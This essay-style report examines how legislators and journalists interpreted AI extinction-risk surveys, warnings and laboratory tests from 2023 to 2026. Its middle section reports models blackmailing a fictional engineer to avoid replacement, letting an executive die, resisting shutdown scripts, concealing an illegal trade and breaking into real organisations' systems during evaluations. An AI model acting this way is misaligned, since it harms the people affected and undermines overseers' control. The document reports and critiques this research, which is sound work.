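In March 2023, the historian Yuval Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, cited the 2022 survey in the New York Times. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance of a fatal crash. They wrote that over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had answered the survey, and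 that half had put the risk from AI at 10% or more.

The claim grew broader as it spread. The Center for Humane Technology said in a recorded talk that "half of AI researchers" saw at least a 10% chance of extinction "from their inability to control AI". That wording matches the question that only 162 people answered, about half of whom gave 10% or more. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) described the respondents as researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to". The claim also lost the question's alternative outcome, severe and permanent disempowerment. A television interview, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, was more careful and kept "nearly half".

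Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* called the statistic "a FALSE claim". That is too harsh a judgment of the number, since "half" is a fair rounding of 48% and close to exact for the question about control. The description of the respondents is harder to defend, because they were conference authors who chose to reply. The plane comparison is also misleading, because aircraft engineers can draw on tests and crash records, whereas the survey asked for guesses. It leaves out the quarter of respondents who saw no risk at all, too.

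In the 2023 survey, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome had fallen to 38%, from 48% previously. Across all four questions, that share ranged from 38% to 51%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Even specialists are slightly inconsistent in how they word the threshold. Grace and colleagues write "at least" 10% in their abstract but "greater than" 10% in one passage of their results, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also uses the stronger form. The two wordings give different shares when people answer exactly 10%, a common round-number answer.

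Lord Strasburger was still using the older survey in January 2026, when he told the House of Lords that "a majority" of researchers had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. He added that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry (Hansard, 2026). His threshold for acceptable risk was so low that the error made no difference to his argument.

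### One sentence, several readings

In May 2023, many leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no probability or date, only a recommendation, so people who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could both have signed it. Expert opinion ranges even more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks the chance is effectively zero.

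The New York Times headline *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* turned the recommendation into a warning. That inference is reasonable, since nobody would prioritize a risk they thought was zero. The article also noted that researchers sometimes don't explain how AI would cause such disruption.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the statement in a speech on 26 October 2023 and added his own hedges. He called loss of control an unlikely and extreme case, told people not to lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be serious enough to justify action, and he announced a government institute to test AI models.

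In its February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years and highly likely that they would not within ten. It told the government not to let fears about these risks distract it from AI's opportunities and more immediate risks.

Both readings are consistent with the statement. Sunak and the committee both considered the danger unlikely, but he stressed its severity and the committee stressed how far off it seemed. The committee's wording also shows why undefined terms are risky. On the British intelligence yardstick, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%. The committee can hardly have been using that scale, because it would then have been telling ministers that an existential catastrophe was more likely within a decade than the median researcher thought it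 was over all time.

Legislators' questions can also leave little room for probabilities. At a hearing recorded by UK Parliament, the chair asked witnesses whether language models presented "limited risk or existential risk" and requested "a simple answer". A witness who thought a catastrophe was unlikely but possible would have struggled to give a simple answer.

Members of the Lords were still citing the statement in 2026. In Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Fairfax quoted it without the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, then added as his own opinion that mitigating the risk should be "the" global priority. Lord Goldsmith, also quoted in Hansard, called the statement recent, though it was two and a half years old, and said its signatories had warned that AI "poses an extinction risk". Fairfax and Lord Hunt, who opened a second debate three weeks later, both thanked the campaign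 group ControlAI for help with their speeches. Legislators who cite the same evidence may therefore not have found it independently.

Hunt's debate was about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Baroness Neville-Jones agreed that the danger was real but thought a moratorium impossible in the short term, and Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable. Both could have accepted Strasburger's probabilities and still voted no, because they doubted the policy would prevent much of the harm. Lovkush reports in *A pause on superintelligent AI?* that the minister's reply did not mention superintelligence or catastrophic risk directly. The closest it came was a passage about tracking whether AI could evade human control.

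### The September 2026 warnings

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon warned on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He had just left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. Several current employees agreed with him, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

Coxon stated the belief without qualification but hedged the outcome with "could". Because "could" fits almost any probability, a legislator can't infer from the strength of the belief how likely the outcome is. He also didn't say how many of "the people building AI" hold this belief. Evan Hubinger, one of the colleagues who supported him, was more informative because he gave a number.

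| Who | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "Could" | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Within the next decade |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | "Could" | "In the next few years" |
| Solender's opening sentence | "Could" | In the next decade |
| Axios' explainer | "Non-zero chance" | In the next decade |

Solender's opening extended the deadline in Coxon's prediction by several years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that researchers had "acknowledged" a non-zero chance. "Non-zero" greatly understates Hubinger's estimate, while "acknowledged" makes an opinion sound like an established fact. Coxon was more conditional in an interview in WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), saying that "if you extrapolate" from current abilities, AI systems "could cause extreme havoc".

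Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu promoted the kill-switch bill he had introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Moran, despite his own bill, called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that AI needed to flourish.

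Others rejected the warnings or the proposed response. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fears overstated and said companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, an objection that would apply even if the fears were justified. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, disagreed but wanted regulation to start with the industry.

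The ranking Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their credibility. Yet the lawmaker also thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, one of the measures the warning had prompted. This was partly because a committee would save the lawmaker's own staff from having to study the subject.

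Some members doubted the motives behind the warnings, especially after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for slower progress. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, said anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company, "so there's something else going on there". Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected that large companies wanted regulation to suppress competition (both remarks are in Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as a blunder or as "fear marketing" before a stock offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

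The marketing theory doesn't fit Coxon well, because he had left the company and surrendered his shares. It would also be odd marketing for an employee to say, as Hubinger did, that the company has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Downing's point is stronger, but a company may sincerely fear a technology and keep building it because its rivals will build it anyway, as Hunt had argued in the Lords. Knott's suspicion about the rules the companies prefer could be right even if the danger is real. None of these arguments about motive establishes how probable extinction is.

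Congress did little before the elections. The House left for a six-week recess with no broad AI bill scheduled, and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups distrusted the Senate talks that OpenAI favoured. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban in September, but it had not become law by early December, when Sanders again demanded one in the Senate (*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Newsweek, 2026). None of the other bills appears to have passed either. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, so those who had promised to act in the next Congress will have a chance to do so.

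It isn't possible to tell from news reports what moved the members who did respond. They may have reacted to the unusually blunt wording, to the fact that the warning came from an insider who had given up money to speak, or to its timing, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI testing bill a week after Coxon's post, but their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), cited "recent incidents" of AI agents hacking into websites. Several of the bills also predated the warnings. With a single episode and no comparison group, nobody can tell whether "a 10% chance" from the same person, or "could kill us all" in a quieter month, would have had the same effect.

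### The case against using extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard figures such as Hubinger's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a state that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to those who disagree. They say a forecaster whose number supports a burdensome restriction must therefore be able to explain that number, and that no method can supply the explanation.

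- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers. There is no set of similar events for extinction by AI.
- **Theory.** Physics lets scientists estimate the danger from large asteroids by extrapolating from small ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how people will govern it.
- **Personal judgement.** What remains is guesswork, and the guesses differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters said almost zero.
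- **Track records.** A good record on elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction. Ordinary scoring also barely penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is identical except for never going below 1%. Telling them apart by their overall scores could take a hundred million forecasts.
- **Bias.** People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Averaging their answers doesn't remove a bias that they share.

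In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that merely average researchers' numbers. Governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, they argue, and should reject restrictions on AI development. To show that such numbers also communicate poorly, they cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered her 15% estimate of the risk optimistic.

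The argument about missing cases and theory is convincing, and Grace largely accepts it. She agrees that the survey answers are probably unreliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. But she replies that policy always involves guessing. A government that leaves AI alone is betting that the danger is small, and the informed guesses of thousands of researchers may be better than the unstated guess of one official. The surveys also refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, even if the 5% figure is inaccurate.

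The point about track records is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator could examine only the forecasts of rare events instead of the overall score. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 500 unrelated events, about five should happen, and the chance of none happening would be under 1%. Exaggeration would show up long before a hundred million forecasts. This check wouldn't prove that the forecaster's skill carried over to AI, so the objection about missing cases still holds.

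A reader who commented on the essay raised the more damaging objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would increase it, which they say is likely. They also ask more firmly for policies that work if the risk is negligible than for policies that work if it is high. They defend a similar asymmetry in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but a reader who worries more about irreversible harm could reasonably put the burden on the developers.

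Whether rough numbers are useful also depends on how much the policy costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI disaster would cause $10 trillion in damage and a safety measure would prevent 1% of it. If the measure costs $1 billion, it breaks even at a 1% chance of disaster ($1 billion ÷ $100 billion). Going by their median estimates, the tournament's AI experts would support it and the forecasters would oppose it. At $100 million, the break-even point falls to 0.1% and both groups would support the measure. At $10 billion, it rises to 10% and both would oppose it. The groups' disagreement therefore affects the decision only at the $1 billion cost. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that both medians may be far too high, and that possibility is a good reason to demand better evidence for expensive restrictions than for cheap precautions.

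The probability of extinction from AI depends on what companies and governments do to prevent it, but forecasters rarely say what they have assumed about this. A legislator considering a proposed law needs estimates of the risk with and without it, and a survey that asks only for "the probability" of extinction provides neither.

### Belief and plausibility

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Its example is a six-sided die with one side known to have a star, two known to be blank, and three unknown. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six.

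- **Probability:** one of the three visible sides has a star, so a natural estimate is 1/3.
- **Belief:** only one side out of six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree of 1/6.
- **Plausibility:** only two sides out of six definitely do not have a star, so the evidence leaves room for one to the degree of 4/6.

The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. Here it is 3/6 because three of the die's six sides are unseen. If you turned the die over and found one more star and two more blanks, belief and plausibility would both become 2/6. The probability would still be 1/3, so a legislator who had asked only for the probability would not notice that it now rested on complete knowledge of the die.

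The distinction between plausibility and belief applies to many AI safety claims. OpenAI was describing plausibility when it wrote that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, and belief when it said it lacked "definitive evidence". Coxon's "could" is also a claim about plausibility. CSET suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that any given AI risk will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Asking either question about the September warnings would have revealed more than asking whether Coxon was sincere.

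Writing the questions would be much easier than answering them with numbers. Nobody has a complete list of the ways AI development could go, as they do for the roll of a die, so experts would still have to judge how much of the uncertainty their evidence resolves. For extinction, the evidence might support only a belief near zero and a plausibility near one, which is about as informative as "we don't know". Reporting both numbers would at least stop officials from mistaking a guess of 10% for a measurement.

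The terms "belief" and "plausibility" could also mislead. CSET considers their familiarity an advantage, but their everyday meanings differ from the technical ones. Coxon's "earnestly believe" referred to conviction, whereas belief in CSET's sense is the part of a claim that the evidence already supports. An expert could be deeply worried about extinction and still report a belief close to zero, and a senator who heard that number without a definition would probably conclude that the expert wasn't worried.

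## Laboratory tests of model misbehaviour, and what changed when incidents followed

Fears that people could lose control of AI rest partly on experiments in which models misbehaved in invented situations. In the best-known experiments, whose results came out in May and June 2025, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email, and many of them used it for blackmail. A year later, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations. Comparing how politicians reacted to the hedged experimental results and to the break-ins gives a rough test of the common belief that lawmakers doubt laboratory findings and act only after something goes wrong.

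### Blackmail at a fictional company

Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, describes the first test. Claude Opus 4 could read the fictional company's internal email, which revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its responses and designed the scenario to leave only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair.

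Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

The researchers hedged these results heavily. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer other options. They called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived" and said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. But they also wrote that the similar results across developers suggested "a more fundamental risk". Of the harmful behaviour, they wrote that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path".

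The 96% figure is easy to misread because it applies only to models that are already in the dilemma:

share of deployments with blackmail = share in which such a dilemma arises × rate of blackmail when it does.

The experiment measured only how often a model resorts to blackmail once it faces a dilemma, and the dilemma it tested left almost no alternatives. To use invented numbers, if one deployment in 100,000 produced a similar dilemma, and a model with more options resorted to blackmail in 10% of those cases, blackmail would occur in one deployment in a million. A single company could reasonably ignore that risk, but a regulator responsible for ten million deployments would expect ten cases.

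According to Fortune (2025), news headlines in May 2025 claimed that Claude Opus 4 "will scheme", which turned a test result into a prediction. Another Fortune story opened by saying that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". The present tense makes this sound like a habit, although the next paragraph explained that the scenario was fictional. Nolan's headline included the condition that the models' goals or existence were under threat, and the summary below it added that the experiments left them few options. The UN's scientific panel later dropped the laboratory condition from a similar claim, as described earlier.

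### Models that kept working past a shutdown

The blackmail rates come from models that newer ones have since replaced. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines in detail a shutdown experiment that included two newer models, GPT-5 and Grok 4. In the experiment, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

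Clearer instructions reduced the models' resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions also explained how to shut down.

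Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that the experiment gives little support to fears of an existential catastrophe. It was one study of one harmless task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite a clear instruction came from one model. The argument is convincing about catastrophe, but a regulator with a narrower question, such as whether operators can reliably stop an AI agent, has more reason to worry, because a stop command that works only with the right wording isn't a dependable safeguard.

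### Lessons from research on apes

The most detailed criticism of such experiments came from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare these experiments to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

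Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in research on "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend.

The first is a reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

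Many studies also lack a proper control. In one, models instructed to give wrong answers to dangerous questions did so, which may show only that models follow instructions.

The third weakness is that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down may just be handling contradictory instructions. Summerfield and colleagues point out that nobody would be alarmed by a model that wavered between recommending two desserts.

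Finally, they object to verbs that imply human intentions, such as "pretend", forms of which appear 137 times in one paper. They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. The audience learns little from the performance about how the actor behaves at home.

Summerfield and colleagues use the blackmail study as one of their examples. According to its own supplementary material, the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Summerfield and colleagues write that the methods are too weak for strong claims "either way", so a sceptic who cites them as proof that scheming is a myth is also misreading them.

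Researchers who run contrived tests reply that such tests can still show what a model can do. In one experiment, a model made an illegal insider trade and then concealed it. The researchers wrote that they did not aim to draw conclusions about how likely this behaviour is, and offered the result as "an existence proof". It is better to discover the behaviour in a test with a fictional company than at a real one, and one example is enough to refute the claim that models never do this.

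This reply holds for capability (what a model can do) but not for propensity (what it tends to do). The two are easy to confuse here because the 96% figure looks like a measure of propensity. The actor comparison also has a weakness, because an agent with access to real email could harm someone by playing a blackmailer, whether or not it had anything like an intention.

There is less evidence that the verbs themselves mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 Americans. Most read one of two versions of the same neutral articles, one about how models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other about "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on almost every question, including whether humans might lose control of AI. A separate group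 of 97 read articles about severe dangers, and afterwards thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

The result suggests that an article's claims matter more than its verbs. But the experiment lasted a single sitting, and "think" is much milder than "blackmail" or "scheme", which imply wrongdoing by the model.

### In Congress and on television

The blackmail test soon came up in Congress. On 25 June 2025, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians". According to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the paper in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". Dunn also raised research on "sleeper agents", models that could behave normally for months before activating. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by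 playing a clip from the film *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army", which went far beyond anything the experiments had shown.

About a year later, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the study "irresponsible". He said on Fox Business that its creators had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result", and that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the setup. He added that nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild" (Fox Business, *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*).

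Sacks was right that the scenario was engineered, as Anthropic had said. Heavy revision of the prompt is also a good reason to distrust the exact blackmail rate. But models could instead accept being replaced, and GPT-4.1 refrained from blackmail in a fifth of runs. Revising the prompt mainly to work on Claude would not easily explain why other developers' models behaved in much the same way.

The study's admirers could be just as careless in describing it. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, told the same channel that "every single one" of the models had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", but in the blackmail test Anthropic had given the models access to the email.

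### The break-ins of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called the intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own and had escaped from an isolated test environment.

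OpenAI explained that this happened during an internal evaluation "which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation" (quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The agent had therefore been told to hack, though not to attack Hugging Face. The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, conveys the escape but omits the instruction. The article also quotes Sam Altman's drier description, "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

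The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but the figure depends on how often a test happened to give a model a route to real targets, so, like the 96%, it is not a general rate of misbehaviour.

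Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online. The company wrote that no model had deliberately tried to escape, and it mainly blamed the test setup, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

That account is plausible but convenient for Anthropic, and some details complicate it. The oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. Only the newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic called this pattern "consistent with" better behaviour in more advanced models, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. It was also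 discussing an independent review with METR.

Chan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, attributed to the company almost the opposite of what it had written. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treated the harm just as seriously, but kept the condition and didn't invent an escape. So accounts of real incidents also lose their qualifications when they are retold.

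### A bill drafted before the breach

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) said the danger "is no longer theoretical" and cited the Hugging Face breach.

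The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause. The breach could have influenced the bill's timing and how it was promoted, but probably not its basic design.

The draft also suggests that the bill's writers took laboratory findings seriously. The events that would allow the government to step in include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its abilities from a monitor, behaviours that researchers had reported mainly from experiments. One of the bill's supporters, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, cited such experiments in the press release and kept the qualifier "in controlled testing".

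According to the release, the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the recent incidents. That is doubtful for the Hugging Face breach, because the bill covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agent was taking part in an evaluation. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent inside another company's systems was no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation still fell under that term.

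The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Without it, companies might have to report every simulated blackmail attempt and would have a reason to run fewer tests. But it assumes that tests have no effects outside the test environment, and the July incidents showed that this isn't always true.

The breach also did not confirm what the earlier experiments had suggested. Lieu said that AI systems can "even resist human intervention", but Anthropic found no sign that a model in its own incidents was pursuing an independent goal, and OpenAI's agent was in a test that called for hacking. "No longer theoretical" therefore accurately describes hacking by AI agents, but the evidence for resistance to shutdown still came mostly from the laboratory.

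### Whether the incidents changed minds

Other lawmakers cited the July events. In August, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to monitor AI systems that help improve AI. The announcement from Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, mentioned the breach and kept the detail that it began "during an internal evaluation". But a hacking test that went wrong is weak evidence about self-improving AI.

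On 19 November, Whitesides, Moran and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, launched a House caucus on AI safety with 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the caucus's press release, which said the breaches had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks". Smalley's own summary repeated the incorrect claim that Anthropic's models "broke out" of their test environments.

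The record doesn't support the common belief that lawmakers doubted the experiments until the incidents changed their minds. Dunn and Krishnamoorthi took the danger seriously in 2025, and the best-documented sceptic, Sacks, is not a legislator. Moran attended the June 2025 hearing, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). His attendance doesn't show what he thought of the blackmail test, but he introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June 2026, a month before the breach.

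Much else had changed between the hearing and the caucus:

- **Abilities.** Lawmakers were "already on edge" about the hacking skills of new models before OpenAI's disclosure, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).
- **Government action.** On 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to give the government early access to advanced models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline. In an op-ed, Lieu used that episode to argue for his bill, because officials had needed to improvise with a trade law.
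- **Other bills.** House members had proposed a rival plan about two months before the breach. A separate bill on audits, introduced on the same day as Lieu's, came from an earlier and broader one, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports.
- **Public opinion.** The caucus began after the September extinction warnings and the midterm elections. Its press release cited polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue.

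The incidents probably still mattered, because they had identifiable victims and nobody could dismiss them as the product of a carefully written prompt. They gave lawmakers who were already worried a stronger argument and a reason to hurry, and may have helped them recruit colleagues. A better test would compare members who publicly dismissed the 2025 experiments with members who had said nothing about them, and check which of them sponsored AI safety bills after July 2026.

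## How legislators decide how much evidence is enough

A lawmaker can accept that a danger may be real and still refuse to act without better evidence. Legislators rarely state how much evidence they require, but readers can often infer it from letters, committee reports and veto messages.

In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up a federal institute for AI safety. They complained that researchers in the field often published results that nobody could reproduce, with little review by outside experts. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, signed the letter, and eight months later she raised similar objections to a bill in California, her home state.

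### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for AI models that cost over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. This summary is based on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's successor.

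In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren told Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standardised tests that could show with confidence whether a model could cause the harms the bill covered, so she called its requirements "premature". She saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation.

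On the same day, 7 August 2024, four professors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, urged lawmakers to pass the bill. According to TIME, they wrote that the next generation of AI would pose "severe risks" if "developed without sufficient care and oversight". They attached no probability to this conditional claim. They called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

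Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, claimed "substantial evidence" of catastrophic, though not necessarily existential, risks. He cited a news report that experts had "shown" that models were fast approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons. He also quoted the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected models to soon be able to create new pathogens, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST had named biological weapons as a concern. Most of this was expert opinion about future models, which was a reasonable basis for worry but did not justify the word "shown".

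The two legislators were arguing about what the science showed, but neither letter mentioned the most relevant experiments, the RAND and OpenAI trials published that January. The trials had found no statistically significant help from AI, which would have supported Lofgren's case, though only modestly because they were small.

Wiener's best argument was that legislators would never pass any law if they waited for standards to become completely clear. Lofgren had asked for less than that, only "further study", but she hadn't said what result would satisfy her.

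Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't explain what such an analysis would contain or what finding would justify a law. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

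Newsom's other main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He offered no evidence for this forecast, so he held the bill's supporters to a higher standard of evidence than himself. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power. The burden SB 1047 would have placed on companies probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggests.

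### Which complaints have lasted

The House committee's complaint was fair in 2023, when the evidence on biological weapons included the MIT classroom exercise and Anthropic's largely secret study. It is less true of the field as a whole now. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial despite its null result, and another team has since reanalysed part of it. But much of the evidence about the leading models is still private. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research in 2026, it relied partly on company data that outsiders can't check.

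Lofgren was also right that developers lacked standardised tests. In June 2025, the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto called evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc", and in September 2026 Ajeya Cotra still described the science of loss of control as nascent.

Her remark about mass casualties was accurate, and no AI model is known to have caused any since. But it was a weak objection to the bill, because Wiener was trying to prevent harm from models more capable than those of 2024. She also treated missing evidence of danger as evidence of safety. She allowed that the risks of openly releasing powerful models might justify a precaution, then added, "But current evidence suggests otherwise." The federal report she cited for this recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time", which suggests its writers thought the question was still open.

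Of the objections to SB 1047, later events have most weakened the claim that the dangers were hypothetical. The bill was partly about AI-driven hacking, and in July 2026 AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems. The disclosures don't show that the warnings about biological weapons were right, because those rest on separate evidence.

### The report Newsom commissioned

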